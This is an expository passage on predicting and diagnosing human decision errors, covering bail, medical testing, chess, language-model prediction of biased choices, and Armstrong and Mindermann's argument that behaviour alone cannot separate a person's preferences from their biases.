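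Another defence concedes that people's answers are wrong but holds that they thought for about as long as was sensible. Falk Lieder, Thomas Griffiths and colleagues (2018) make this case in *The anchoring bias reflects rational use of cognitive resources*. In their model, a person starts from an anchor and improves the estimate in steps, each of which takes time. Early steps remove a lot of error and later ones very little, so it makes sense to stop while the estimate is still too close to the anchor. Making the best use of limited time and thinking power is called resource rationality.

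Suppose a clerk at a removals firm quotes prices over the phone. The clerk starts from £400, the price of the last job, but this one will cost the firm £560. Each minute of questions about furniture and stairs halves the gap between the clerk's estimate and the true cost. Every pound of underquoting costs the firm a pound, and every minute on the phone costs it £30.

| Minutes of questions | Quote | Loss from underquoting | Cost of time | Total cost |
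|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | £400 | £160 | £0 | £160 |
| 1 | £480 | £80 | £30 | £110 |
| 2 | £520 | £40 | £60 | £100 |
| 3 | £540 | £20 | £90 | £110 |
| 4 | £550 | £10 | £120 | £130 |

The best policy is to stop after two minutes and quote £520, which is £40 too low. If the last job had been much bigger than this one, the same policy would give a quote that was too high.

Lieder and colleagues tested the idea in experiments where they set the penalties for taking time and for making errors. People moved less far from the anchor when the penalty for time was high and further when the penalty for error was high, as the theory predicts. These experiments are stronger evidence than the model's fit to older findings, because a theorist who can choose the penalties after seeing the behaviour can make almost any behaviour look optimal. The theory is better at explaining why people stop early than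 why they start where they do. The previous job is a reasonable starting point for the clerk, but the number on a wheel of fortune is a poor one, and choosing a better one would take hardly any time.

Kevin Dorst's *Rational Polarization* (2023) argues that people whose opinions predictably drift apart can be rational. In his main example, someone tosses a fair coin out of sight, and you have a few seconds to look at a string of letters with gaps. If the coin landed heads, the gaps can be filled to make a word, as in P_A_ET, and if it landed tails, they can't. If you find "planet", you know that the coin landed heads. If you find nothing, there may be no word or you may have missed it, and it is hard to know how much your confidence in heads should fall. Dorst argues that people can reasonably become more confident of heads on average, while a second group, whose letters can be completed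 only after tails, becomes less confident of heads. Each look makes a person more accurate on average, yet over many tosses the two groups' beliefs move apart.

Dorst thinks political arguments work in much the same way. People look harder for flaws in arguments they dislike, and finding a flaw is clear evidence while failing to find one is not. *Motivated reasoning, confirmation bias, and AI risk theory* describes a study by Taber and Lodge (2006) that fits this account. People with the strongest beliefs and the most knowledge spent 25 to 50 per cent longer on arguments they disagreed with, mostly criticising them.

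One reply is that the drift depends on not knowing how much a failed search should lower your confidence in heads. An observer with records showing that you find half of the words that exist could work out that the chance of heads after a failed search is one third. You find a word a quarter of the time and become certain of heads, and the other three quarters of the time your confidence in heads should be one third, which averages to one half. Opinions that drift for Dorst's reason can therefore be predictably wrong in a way that an observer can correct.

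Another reply is that people may not have good reasons for choosing which side to search. Dorst's theory shows only that one-sided searching can be reasonable step by step. Even if every search improves accuracy, a person who examines only the other side's arguments could have spent some of that time on their own side's. There is some evidence that wishes affect judgment directly. *Motivated reasoning, confirmation bias, and AI risk theory* describes an experiment by Hubeny, Nahon and Gawronski (2026), who gave people a personality test and then assigned them at random to teams such as "team France", falsely telling them that their team matched their personality. Their judgments leaned slightly but clearly towards the new team, and their earlier beliefs could not explain this.

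### Wrong answers and bad reasoning

An answer is wrong if it misses the truth, but the person who gave it reasoned badly only if they could have done better with the time and facts they had. The premise that human errors are regular requires only that people's answers be wrong in a predictable direction. Many of the disputed biases therefore still support it, even if Lieder, Griffiths and Dorst are right about why people have them.

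A machine that could compare a new job with every past job in a second would quote £560. It could correctly conclude that the removals clerk's £520 was too low and that the clerk's quotes stay too close to the price of the last job, but not that the clerk had reasoned badly, because a third minute of questions would have cost £30 and saved only £20. The machine gives a better quote because its time costs almost nothing.

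Now suppose the firm keeps a ledger of quotes and actual costs, which shows that the clerk always covers three quarters of the distance from the last price to the right one. The remaining gap is then a third of the distance already covered. The clerk has moved from £400 to £520, so adding a third of that £120 gives £560, a sum that takes a few seconds. A clerk who had read the ledger and still quoted £520 would be reasoning badly. The machine can correct the quote without information about whether the clerk had read the ledger, because the quote is £520 either way, but it would need that information to criticise the clerk fairly.

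An experiment can sometimes show that people were able to do better than they did. In Wason's card puzzle, people are given a rule such as "every card with a vowel on one side has an odd number on the other". They see a vowel, a consonant, an odd number and an even number, and choose which cards to turn over to test the rule. Only the vowel and the even number can show that the rule is false, but in a meta-analysis of 228 experiments only about a quarter of people turned over the even number. Dawson and colleagues (2002) gave people a rule that implied they might die early. According to *Motivated reasoning, confirmation bias, and AI risk theory*, about half of them looked for disconfirming evidence properly, compared with about 15 per cent of the others. The puzzle was no easier, so many people who usually fail it could probably solve it if they wanted the rule to be false.

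## Finding predictable mistakes in human decisions

The second premise of the argument is that a strong enough predictor can find the regularities in human error. Psychologists were testing a modest version of this idea long before machine learning. In 1954 Paul Meehl compared two ways of predicting outcomes such as whether a patient would recover or a student would pass. In clinical prediction, a professional weighs the facts in their head, while in statistical prediction, a formula combines them the same way every time. Meehl gathered about twenty studies, and the professionals did clearly better in at most one.

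In 1979 Robyn Dawes showed that even simple formulas, which added up a few relevant scores and gave each the same weight, tended to predict better than experts did. In 2000 William Grove and colleagues reviewed 136 studies comparing formulas with professional judgment and found that the formulas were about 10 per cent more accurate on average. Depending on the analysis, the formulas were clearly better in 33 to 47 per cent of the studies and the professionals in 6 to 16 per cent. In the rest, the two were about equally accurate.

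These comparisons showed that people often predict less accurately than the available facts would allow, but many of the studies had flaws. A study of hiring, for example, might follow only the applicants the firm hired, so nobody could check whether the firm was right to reject the others. The firm might also have cared about qualities that the formula ignored.

### Bail decisions in New York

Soon after an arrest in New York City, a judge decides whether the defendant will wait for trial at home or in jail. When the cases below took place, state law required judges to consider only whether the defendant would come back to court. In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2017) used the records of 758,027 defendants whose cases came up between 2008 and 2013. They trained an algorithm to estimate a defendant's chance of missing court from the current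 charge, criminal record and age, then tested it on other defendants from the same records. The algorithm combines many small decision trees, which are short series of yes-or-no questions. Each new tree focuses on the cases the earlier trees got most wrong.

The algorithm predicted a 62.6 per cent chance of missing court for the riskiest 1 per cent of defendants. Judges released 48.5 per cent of these defendants, and 56.3 per cent of those released missed court, so the judges had not been picking out the safe ones.

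A judge might still have known that a defendant would probably miss court and reasonably released them, believing that jail does great harm. To test this, Kleinberg and colleagues compared strict judges with lenient ones. Judges get cases almost at random, because the assignment depends on who is on duty, and a courthouse's defendants are much alike from one Monday to the next. The most lenient fifth of judges released 82.9 per cent of defendants, and the next fifth released 6.6 percentage points fewer. If the two groups ranked defendants correctly and differed only in how much risk they would accept, the stricter group would have jailed everyone the lenient group jailed, plus the next riskiest people. These additional people could all have come from the riskiest 12 per cent of defendants, but only a third did. The rest came from the whole range of risk, including people who were very likely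 to return to court.

The comparison also deals with the largest gap in the records, which don't show how jailed defendants would have behaved if released. Kleinberg and colleagues started with the people lenient judges had released, whose behaviour they knew, and calculated what would have happened if some of them had gone to jail instead. This requires no guesses because a person in jail cannot skip court. The stricter judges jailed 6.6 more defendants in every 100, which cut missed court dates by 9.9 per cent. They could have achieved the same cut by jailing only 2.8 more in every 100 if they had followed the algorithm's ranking.

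The best-known result is for a bigger change, in which the algorithm's ranking decides every case. Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018) report that this would cut missed court dates, which they call "crime", by 24.7 per cent with the same number of people in jail, or cut the number in jail by 41.9 per cent with no more missed court dates. Out of every 1,000 defendants, the judges jailed 264, and 113 of those they released missed court. With the same number in jail, the algorithm would have reduced the 113 to about 85.

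This result depends on a guess about how defendants whom judges had jailed would behave if the algorithm released them. Kleinberg and colleagues assumed that they would behave like released defendants with similar records. They use gang tattoos to show how this could go wrong. If judges know that young defendants with gang tattoos often miss court and jail all of them, the young defendants they release will be unusually likely to attend, and the algorithm will wrongly predict the same for the tattooed ones. To see how much such knowledge could matter, they tried a very pessimistic assumption, roughly that everyone the most lenient judges had jailed would have missed court. The fall in missed court dates was still 58 per cent as large as under the original assumption.

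The judges may also have had aims besides getting people back to court. But the same ranking would also have reduced re-arrests, including a 13.3 per cent cut in those for murder, rape and robbery. When Kleinberg and colleagues required that the share of black and Hispanic people in jail not rise, almost all of the gain remained. In Philadelphia in 1981, researchers gave guidelines based on predicted risk to a randomly chosen half of 16 judges. Those judges then released more of the lowest-risk defendants and fewer of the highest-risk ones. Judges who had already judged the risk correctly and released risky people on purpose would have had little reason to change, although some may simply have followed official advice.

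### A model of the judges that beat the judges

Kleinberg and colleagues also trained an algorithm to predict judges' decisions instead of defendants' behavior. It used the same facts about each defendant to estimate how likely a judge was to jail them. The researchers gave it no information about who later missed court, so it could learn only what judges usually do. This "predicted judge" still did better than the real judges, who also see how defendants dress and behave in the courtroom. The table compares three ways of choosing additional people to jail from among those whom the most lenient judges released.

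| Who chooses the additional people | Additional jailing needed to cut missed court dates by 9.9% | Cut from jailing 6.6 more in every 100 |
|---|---|---|
| The second most lenient fifth of judges | 6.6 in every 100 | 9.9% |
| The predicted judge | 4.7 in every 100 | 13.4% |
| The algorithm that predicts defendants | 2.8 in every 100 | 20.1% |

A model of a person's decisions can be more accurate than the person because it leaves out the random variation in them. Suppose a judge compares two defendants whose real chances of missing court are 30 and 20 per cent. Her estimates are correct on average, but her mood shifts each one up or down by 8 points at random. One time in four, she will rate the safer defendant at 28 and the riskier one at 22, and rank them in the wrong order. A model that has learned her average estimates will always rank them correctly. But if she also tends to overestimate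 the safer defendant's risk by 15 points, the model will copy that tendency and rank them wrongly every time. Dawes described the method in 1971 and called it bootstrapping.

A model trained on many judges might do well only because it combines their opinions, much as the average of many guesses is often better than a single one. Kleinberg and colleagues therefore trained separate models on individual judges who had each heard at least 5,000 cases. These models also did better than the real judges.

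The table roughly divides the judges' errors into noise and bias. The predicted judge achieves between a third and a half of the possible improvement, depending on the column used, only by being consistent. The rest comes from weighing the recorded facts better than judges usually do. Using the same records and a stricter test, Rambachan and Ludwig (2024) found in *Empirical Analysis of Prediction Mistakes in New York City Pretrial Data* that at least a fifth of the 25 busiest judges treated high-risk and low-risk defendants too much alike. This is bias rather than noise, because such judges consistently underestimate the risk of the most dangerous defendants relative to the safest ones.

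Whether a mistake looks like bias or noise depends on what the records contain. A judge who is always harsher on badly dressed defendants is biased, but the New York files don't describe clothes, so the resulting decisions look like noise. An observer with a camera in the courtroom might find a pattern in them. The predicted judge's success shows only that whatever influenced the judges outside the file, whether mood, clothes or something else, did more harm than good overall. The judges were also least consistent with the riskiest defendants, treating some of them as low risk.

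The findings are not limited to New York. Kleinberg and colleagues repeated the work on 151,461 people charged with serious crimes in 40 large American counties, this time counting re-arrests as well as missed court dates. The algorithm's ranking would have cut the combined total by 18.8 per cent with no more people in jail, and the predicted judge again did better than the judges. But these calculations all assume that judges would follow the algorithm, and the New York judges seem to have given little weight to the simple six-question risk score they already had.

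Julia Dressel and Hany Farid found that members of the public could predict whether defendants would reoffend as accurately as statistical algorithms could. *The limits of human predictions of recidivism* (Lin, Jung and colleagues, 2020) repeated the experiment and got nearly the same result under similar conditions, but found that the algorithms were more accurate than people on three other datasets. The difference was especially large when people did not learn immediately whether each prediction was right. Judges never learn whether the people they jail would have reoffended if released, so they can't use those cases to correct their habits.

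### Heart attack tests

Doctors deciding which patients to test for a heart attack have a similar problem, because they rarely learn what a test would have found in the people they didn't test. *Diagnosing Physician Error* (Mullainathan and Obermeyer, 2019) studied 246,265 visits to the emergency department of a large American hospital between 2010 and 2015. A doctor who suspects a blocked artery can order a stress test, which makes the heart work harder, or have a specialist put an instrument into the arteries and look. The second test is expensive and can occasionally cause a stroke or kidney failure. Mullainathan and Obermeyer trained an algorithm on up to 16,405 facts about each patient to predict whether testing would lead to treatment for a blockage.

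On average, the tests seemed to be good value, at $89,714 per year of life gained. But for the 20 per cent of tested patients with the lowest predicted risk, they cost $1,352,466 per year of life gained, and 62 per cent of all tests cost more than $150,000 per year gained, a common limit for what is worth paying. The hospital was testing many people who were predictably unlikely to benefit.

It was also failing to test people who needed testing. Doctors tested only 38.3 per cent of the patients in the algorithm's highest risk group. The algorithm's predictions for untested patients were clearly too high, however, so this figure alone does not show that doctors had overlooked the others. The predictions implied that testing the untested high-risk patients would have found 2,738 blockages, ten times as many as the doctors' tests had found in the same sample. The doctors had information that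 the algorithm lacked, such as electrocardiograms, which record the heart's electrical activity. When Mullainathan and Obermeyer added these recordings for the patients who had them, the predicted risk fell for 97.5 per cent of patients.

The researchers therefore looked at what happened to the untested patients. Under the rules emergency doctors commonly use, a patient with more than a 2 per cent chance of serious heart trouble in the next 30 days should be considered for testing. The highest-risk group made up only 0.15 per cent of the untested patients, but 15.6 per cent of that group had serious heart trouble within 30 days and 3.3 per cent died. If the doctors had skipped the tests because they knew these patients were safe, far fewer would have become ill.

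Some shifts at the hospital also test more than others, and which shift a patient arrives on is largely chance. High-risk patients who arrived during the shifts that tested most were 2.5 percentage points less likely to die in the following year, a reduction of 32 per cent. Among patients as a whole, the extra testing made no clear difference.

A hospital that earns money from each test has a reason to test too many people, but that can't explain why it leaves the riskiest patients untested. Mullainathan and Obermeyer looked for the cause by comparing the model that best predicted doctors' decisions with the one that best predicted test results. The model of doctors' decisions was much simpler. Doctors also gave too much weight to noticeable symptoms and to those that people associate with heart attacks, such as chest pain. This is closer to a psychological explanation than anything in the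 bail study, but it is still indirect, because a doctor might follow a simple rule out of habit, lack of time or a wrong belief about the heart.

The pattern is useful even though its cause isn't settled. A manager who knew only that the hospital tested too much might tell its doctors to copy colleagues who test less. But those colleagues also test fewer of the high-risk patients, so the advice would save money but lead to more deaths. Advice about which patients to test would avoid this.

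### Chess endgames

Nobody can be sure what the right decision was in each bail or hospital case, but in some chess positions the right moves are certain. By working backwards from finished games, programmers have solved every position with six or fewer pieces on the board, and their tables show whether perfect play from each one leads to a win, a loss or a draw. *Assessing Human Error Against a Benchmark of Perfection* (Anderson, Kleinberg and Mullainathan, 2016) used these tables to study 24.6 million positions from amateur internet games and 880,000 from tournaments between the world's strongest players. The paper counted a move as a blunder if it turned a won position into a draw or a loss, or a drawn position into a loss.

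The chance of a blunder depended mostly on how many of the available moves were blunders. A simple formula fitted the results quite well:

chance of a blunder = b / (c × (n − b) + b)

Here n is the number of legal moves and b is the number that are blunders. The number c is how many times more likely the player is to choose any one sound move than any one blunder. It was about 15 for the amateurs and about 100 for the top players. With ten legal moves, the formula gives these chances:

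| Blunders among ten legal moves | Amateurs | Top players |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.8% | 0.4% |
| 5 | 6.3% | 1.0% |
| 9 | 37.5% | 8.3% |

Anderson and colleagues found that, in real games, a top player with nine bad moves to avoid is more likely to go wrong than an amateur with three. They then trained an algorithm to tell blunders from sound decisions, using equal numbers of each, so that guessing would be right half the time. The algorithm was right 75 per cent of the time, compared with 55 per cent when it used only the players' ratings and 53 per cent when it used only the time left on the clock. They also showed chess players on the internet pairs of positions and asked in which of the two somebody had blundered. The algorithm was better at this than the 720 people who took part, answering correctly 79 per cent of the time against their 69 per cent.

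Anderson and colleagues' model mostly predicted that chess players make more mistakes in harder positions. This pattern isn't a bias like anchoring, because it gives the chance of a mistake but doesn't show which wrong move the player will choose or why. In a few common positions, however, stronger players blundered more often than weaker ones, although they had a certain win and nothing to gain from a risky move. Something that good players learn may mislead them there, but the researchers did not identify it.

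In their data, players who spent longer on a move were also more likely to blunder, even in identical positions, probably because the ones who hesitated didn't know what to do. An adviser who mistook this correlation for a cause would wrongly encourage people to spend less time thinking.

### Predicting one person's biased choice

The algorithms for bail, heart attacks and chess learned from many decisions of one kind. A language model might be able to predict a person's mistake without such records, from what it has learned about people in general and a few facts about that person. *Predicting Biased Human Decision-Making with Large Language Models in Conversational Settings* (Pilli and Nallur, 2026) tested this on 1,648 people. Each chatted with a computer program that gave them one of six classic decision problems. Three of the problems tested the framing effect, in which people choose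 differently when the same options are described in another way, such as when the distance to a restaurant is given in minutes instead of miles. The other three tested status quo bias, a preference for whichever option is presented as the current one. Before the problem, some participants had a simple conversation and others had a complicated one that took effort to follow.

Pilli and Nallur then gave language models the same problems and asked them to predict what each participant had chosen. In one version, the models were given only the text of the problem. In another, they were also given the participant's age, nationality and similar details, and a transcript of the conversation up to the decision. The table gives the accuracy of GPT-4.1, a 2025 OpenAI model. Each problem had two options, so random guessing would be right half the time.

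| Problem | Text only | With personal details and conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing a safe or a risky plan | 52% | 60% |
| Choosing a restaurant | 47% | 48% |
| Public transport or car | 34% | 63% |
| Dividing a budget | 72% | 72% |
| Choosing an investment | 28% | 76% |
| Staying in a job or moving | 61% | 53% |

The two big improvements, for transport and investment, seem to have come mostly from a better guess about people in general. A model that has only the text of a problem can't distinguish between the people who read it, so an accuracy of 28 per cent on the investment problem means that GPT-4.1 was wrong about what most people prefer. Someone who always predicted the opposite option would have been right 72 per cent of the time on that problem and 66 per cent on the transport problem. With all the information about the participants, GPT-4.1 reached 76 and 63 per cent.

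Another test by Pilli and Nallur supports this reading. They replaced everything the participants had said in the conversations with random text, and the accuracy hardly changed, so the model was not relying on what each participant had said.

The models also exaggerated the size of the biases. Pilli and Nallur measured each effect with Cohen's h, which is 0 when the wording changes nobody's choice and about 3.1 when it changes everybody's. After a simple conversation, the effect in the job problem was 0.46 for people and 2.78 for GPT-4.1's imitations of people. In the transport problem, it was 0.23 for people and 2.22 for the imitations. After a complicated conversation, people's bias on the transport problem grew to 0.57, while the model's fell slightly.

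People showed a clear bias in six of twelve cases, counting simple and complicated conversations separately. For nine of the twelve, GPT-4.1 correctly predicted whether people would show a bias. GPT-5, a newer and generally more capable model, was right in only four, fewer than the six it would have gotten by answering "biased" every time. When Pilli and Nallur told GPT-4.1 to be highly susceptible to cognitive biases, it showed a bias in eleven cases, and its score fell to seven. The much stronger models released since then may do better, but GPT-5's result is a reason not to assume that a generally more capable model will be better at predicting human biases.

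Training on human choices is a more direct approach. In 2025 Marcel Binz, Eric Schulz and colleagues published Centaur in *Nature*. They further trained one of Meta's language models on more than ten million choices that over 60,000 people had made in 160 psychology experiments. In nearly every experiment, Centaur predicted the choices of people it had no data on better than psychologists' specialised models did. It could also predict behaviour in some experiments that were not in its training data.

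Critics dispute how much Centaur reveals about the human mind. Jeffrey Bowers and colleagues found that it could recall 256 digits in a memory test where people usually manage about seven, so it does not share the limits of human memory. Sabrina Namazova and colleagues found that it predicted a person's next choice well but behaved unlike people when it had to generate the choices itself. Its predictions draw on the person's real earlier choices, so it may do well by continuing their habits without representing the reasons behind them.

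Centaur was also built to predict what people choose, whether or not they choose well. To tell which of the predicted choices are mistakes, an observer needs a separate standard, such as the solved chess positions or the hospital's records of who later fell ill.

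## Telling a bias from unusual values or private knowledge

A woman plays a slot machine every Friday. She stakes £20, and the machine pays back 90 per cent of stakes on average, so she loses about £2 a week. She may be playing to make money because she believes a win is due. Or she may know the odds, enjoy the noise and the company, and think £2 is a fair price for an evening out. Both explanations predict that she will be back next Friday, but only the first involves a mistake that an adviser could usefully point out.

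She might also know something that an observer doesn't, such as a fault that makes this machine pay out more than usual. A year of steady losses would make that very unlikely, but a record of her wins and losses wouldn't show how much she enjoys herself. The third premise of the argument about advanced AI is that a strong enough predictor can tell mistakes apart from both unusual values and private information.

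### Separating what people want from how they plan

Armstrong and Mindermann (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that behaviour alone cannot settle questions like this one. They describe a person with three mathematical objects. A policy, written π, states what the person would do in every possible situation. A reward function, R, gives each action in each situation a score between −1 and 1 for how much the person wants it. A planner, p, turns any reward function into a policy, and it contains all of the person's good sense and all of their biases. The person's behaviour is what the planner makes of their wants:

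p(R) = π

An observer sees a policy π and wants to work out the planner p and reward function R behind it. By Theorem 1, for every policy π and every reward function R, there is a planner p for which p(R) = π. The proof is to let p be the planner that returns π whatever reward function it is given. So the gambler could want anything, such as to become a champion swimmer, if her planner sends her to the slot machine regardless.

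Nobody would take that explanation seriously, but the same difficulty appears throughout science. Infinitely many curves pass through any set of points on a graph, and scientists usually choose a simple one. This preference for simple explanations is called Occam's razor. The surprising part of Armstrong and Mindermann's paper is their argument that it doesn't help here. They give three absurd explanations that fit any behaviour and are also very simple:

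| What the person wants | How the person plans |
|---|---|
| Nothing (every action scores 0) | Follows π whatever they want |
| To do what π prescribes (that action scores 1, all others 0) | Always picks the action with the highest score |
| To avoid what π prescribes (that action scores −1, all others 0) | Always picks the action with the lowest score |

Armstrong and Mindermann measure a description's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it, which mathematicians call its Kolmogorov complexity. Suppose the shortest program that produces the gambler's whole policy is a million characters long. Any program that produces a planner and a reward function for her can also produce her policy, with a short added instruction to run the planner on the reward function. If that instruction takes 50 characters, no explanation of her behaviour can be shorter than 999,950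 characters. Each of the absurd explanations consists of the policy and a line or two more, so it might take 1,000,050 characters, at most 100 more than the shortest possible explanation.

The result depends a little on the programming language, since somebody could invent one in which the sensible explanation is a single character. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore restrict the result to languages that can express simple steps briefly. They also considered penalising slow programs, and found that the absurd explanations still did well.

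They then argue that a sensible explanation would be much longer. It would have to state how far anchoring shifts each price a person would pay, and why the effect seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. It would also have to take sides on disputed questions. In a 1974 study of a well-known puzzle about gambles, Slovic and Tversky found that people disagreed about which choice was rational, and that some changed their minds after hearing an argument.

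This part of the case is a conjecture, and it has a gap. A sensible explanation is complicated, but its complexity should be compared with that of human behaviour, which is also complicated. If people's brains really do form wants and pursue them imperfectly, the shortest program for the gambler's behaviour might use her actual wants and biases. The sensible explanation would then be about as short as the absurd ones, or slightly shorter.

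Another of their results doesn't depend on the conjecture. In the sensible explanation, the gambler has wants R and plans with p. If both are reversed, she wants the opposite of R and plans as if her wants were the reverse of what they are. The two reversals cancel out, so her behaviour is identical. An instruction to find the highest score is about as long as one to find the lowest, so we can't use simplicity to tell whether she likes money and pursues it fairly well or hates money and is fairly bad at avoiding it.

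An AI that tried to help people based on the wrong explanation could do great harm, and it could not avoid this risk by choosing a cautious plan. Armstrong and Mindermann apply a result by Everitt and colleagues (2017) about regret, the difference between the best available outcome and the one a plan achieves. If the AI has no idea what the person wants, every plan has at least half the worst possible regret under some possible set of wants.

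### Why more intelligence does not remove the problem

The theorem already assumes that the observer knows the gambler's policy perfectly, including what she would do in situations that have never arisen. A cleverer observer with more data would predict her better, but it could learn nothing about her behavior beyond what the theorem assumes. More data can resolve some other ambiguities about what a person wants, because an observer who knows that the person chooses perfectly can learn more by watching them in more situations. Here the observer doesn't know how well the person chooses, so the ambiguity may remain however much data it has.

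Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that an observer must start with normative assumptions, meaning beliefs about which wants are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. Suppose the casino puts up a notice giving the odds, and an observer assumes that 40 per cent of players who want money would keep playing after reading it, compared with 90 per cent of those who play for fun. If the gambler seemed equally likely to want money or fun beforehand and she keeps playing, the chance that she wants money falls from 50 to 31 per cent. The notice is useful evidence only because of the two assumed percentages, and to measure them the observer would need to know already which players wanted money.

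Researchers who use resource rationality, an approach that explains biases as the best use of limited thinking time, make a normative assumption of this sort. They assume that people think for about as long as is worthwhile, which narrows down the possible planners.

The theorem is much less of a problem when people are trying to state a fact. Someone who guesses that Mount Everest is 11,800 feet high is wrong whatever their tastes, and an observer who knows the true figure can measure the error. The observer only has to assume that the person was trying to be accurate. Even that assumption can be wrong, as with the hospital manager who gives an early date to keep her team working.

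### What speech and other evidence can add

People judge one another's wants and mistakes every day, and their judgments often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge this agreement and conclude that people must share normative assumptions. A language model that had read millions of novels, diaries and letters of advice could plausibly learn these assumptions and apply them to far more evidence than any person could.

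The observer could also ask the gambler why she plays, though strictly the theorem still applies. A complete policy includes her answer to every possible question, so a planner that ignores her wants can produce her words as easily as her visits to the casino. Her answer is evidence only if people mostly say what they think and have some idea of what they want. Almost everyone accepts this, and an AI that accepted it too could dismiss the champion swimmer and the woman who hates money.

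So the theorem doesn't show that an AI would be helpless in practice. But people don't share assumptions about every case, and they often disagree about the ones where they most want advice. If the gambler says every Sunday that she wishes she could stop, then goes back every Friday, some people will think her words show what she wants, and others will think her actions do. Someone who turns down a better-paid job in another city may be showing status quo bias, or may love their home. An AI that had learned its assumptions from people would find both views in what it read. It could report how common each view is, but it would need some further standard to judge that one was mistaken.

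An AI might do better by looking at how a decision was made. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine a poker player with a very strong hand, which loses only if her opponent, Bob, holds the last two tens in the pack. Bob is betting confidently, but she stays in the game. Perhaps she wants his money and has worked out that he is unlikely to have the tens. Or she may love him, want him to win, and have concluded from his confidence that he does have them. Her choice is the same in both cases, but if she were a computer program, an observer could check whether it had calculated the odds from the cards or from Bob's manner. With a human brain, the observer would first have to know what each part of the activity meant, which takes further assumptions.

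Stated forecasts are particularly useful evidence of private knowledge, because events can show whether they were right. *Testing Decision Makers without Counterfactuals* (2026) considers how to tell which of two decision-makers is better informed when nobody sees how the rejected options would have turned out. The paper proves that it is impossible to tell from their decisions alone if they decide one after another. If they decide simultaneously, a test can identify the better-informed one, but only by giving them a reason to choose badly. Requiring them to announce forecasts about the actions they take makes it possible to identify the better-informed one without that drawback. A hospital can check a doctor's claim that nine in ten of the patients she sends home will be well in a month, but there is no comparable test of the gambler's claim that she enjoys herself.

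Another source of evidence is behaviour in situations where the observer already knows what people want. For example, researchers could count chess players' blunders without asking about their values because chess players want to win. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) agrees that behaviour alone doesn't determine what people want, and proposes learning how wants lead to behaviour from cases where the wants are known. An AI could then apply what it had learned to people whose wants are unknown. This assumes that people plan in much the same way in both situations, which seems doubtful for situations as different as a chess game and a marriage.

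### Inferring wants and biases together

Economists and computer scientists who infer preferences from a series of choices usually assume that people do the best they can for themselves, apart from some random variation. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) surveys their methods. Even with this assumption, several reward functions can fit the same behaviour, but the assumption can be good enough to be useful. The survey describes a study that learned drivers' preferences from 110 million trips on Google Maps and used them to recommend routes that were 16 to 24 per cent better on the study's measure.

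The assumption leads to errors when people make the same mistake repeatedly. If many drivers avoid a motorway because they overestimate its traffic jams, the method will infer that they like small roads. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2016), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, make a similar point about someone who smokes every day while wishing to quit. A model could predict each cigarette correctly and still be wrong about what the smoker values.

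Evans and his co-authors therefore gave their program a list of ways people might go wrong. A person might have a false belief, such as thinking that a closed restaurant is open, or might choose partly at random. Or they might discount the future hyperbolically, which means dividing the value of a reward by something like one plus the delay in days. Someone who does this may prefer £110 in 31 days to £100 in 30 days (110/32 is more than 100/31), but when the thirtieth day comes they will take the £100 (100/1 is more than 110/2).

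In one of their examples, a person walking to a vegetarian café passes a donut shop and goes in. Another branch of the donut shop was closer to the starting point, so someone who had simply wanted a donut would have gone there. Suppose this person values a donut at 10 and the café meal at 18, and delay is measured in minutes of walking. The nearer branch is 3 minutes away at the start, so a donut from there is then worth 10/(1 + 3), or 2.5.

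| | Value of the donut shop on the route | Value of the café |
|---|---|---|
| At the start (4 and 6 minutes away) | 10/5 = 2.0 | 18/7 = 2.6 |
| Three minutes later (1 and 3 minutes away) | 10/2 = 5.0 | 18/4 = 4.5 |

The person prefers the café at the start, but prefers the donut once it is a minute away. With these numbers, an observer can infer from the walk that the café meal is worth between 17.5 and 20. If it were worth less, the person would have gone straight to the nearer donut shop, and if it were worth more, they would have resisted the donut. The observer therefore learns about both the person's tastes and their weakness for donuts from a single walk.

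Evans and colleagues compared their program's inferences with those of human volunteers. In one test, a character went to the donut shop twice and to the café once, by a longer route that didn't pass a donut shop. The program gave a 59 per cent probability that the character really preferred the café, and 54 per cent of the 50 volunteers thought so too. A program that didn't allow for temptation inferred that the character preferred donuts. The match with the volunteers is encouraging but weak evidence, since they were split almost evenly. The test also couldn't show who was right, because the characters were invented. Evans and colleagues call for better standards than human judgment.

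The program can infer wants and biases together because its designers gave it a list of biases to look for. That list is a normative assumption. If the character went to the donut shop purely out of habit, the program would have to attribute the visit to taste, temptation, ignorance or chance. A more capable AI could work with a much longer list, but something would still have to determine which entries counted as biases and which as wants.

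### Testing judges for mistakes

In the bail decisions described earlier, a judge who jails a low-risk defendant and releases a high-risk one may have misjudged them. She may instead be deliberately lenient towards certain people, or have noticed something in the courtroom that was missing from the file. Rambachan (2024), in *Identifying Prediction Mistakes in Observational Data*, works out what is needed to rule out the last two explanations.

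An earlier version, Rambachan (2022), gives the details and begins with two ways to excuse any judge's decisions. One is to allow her preferences to depend on every fact in the file. She might mind a missed court date much less from a 24-year-old with two previous arrests than from a 25-year-old with one, and with enough differences of this kind, almost any pattern of decisions makes sense. The other is to assume nothing about how the people she jailed would have behaved if released. She might then have had perfect foresight and jailed only people who would have missed court. Without further assumptions, an observer cannot test whether she makes mistakes.

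Rambachan therefore adds two assumptions. The first, an exclusion restriction, is that certain facts affect only how likely the judge thinks a defendant is to miss court, not how much she would mind if he did. For example, she may treat black and white defendants differently out of prejudice, but a history of missed court dates matters to her only as a sign of risk. The second assumption limits how the jailed defendants could have behaved if released.

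Suppose the judge sees two groups of defendants of the same race and age, with different criminal records. Of the people she releases from group A, 40 per cent miss court. Of the people she jails from group B, at most 25 per cent would have missed court if released. A sensible judge releases people whose risk of missing court is below some threshold and jails those whose risk is above it. The exclusion restriction requires the threshold to be the same for both groups. The people she released had an average risk of 40 per cent, so her threshold must be at least 40 per cent. The people she jailed had an average risk of at most 25 per cent, so her threshold must also be at most 25 per cent. No threshold satisfies both conditions, so she has ranked the defendants wrongly.

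Private knowledge can't explain her decisions. She may well have noticed things in the courtroom and released only the people from group A who seemed most reliable, but 40 per cent of those people still missed court. If she had jailed 100 of them and instead released 100 of the group B defendants she jailed, at least 15 fewer defendants would have missed court, with the same number in jail. Unusual preferences can't explain her decisions either, unless she cares about something that the exclusion restriction rules out.

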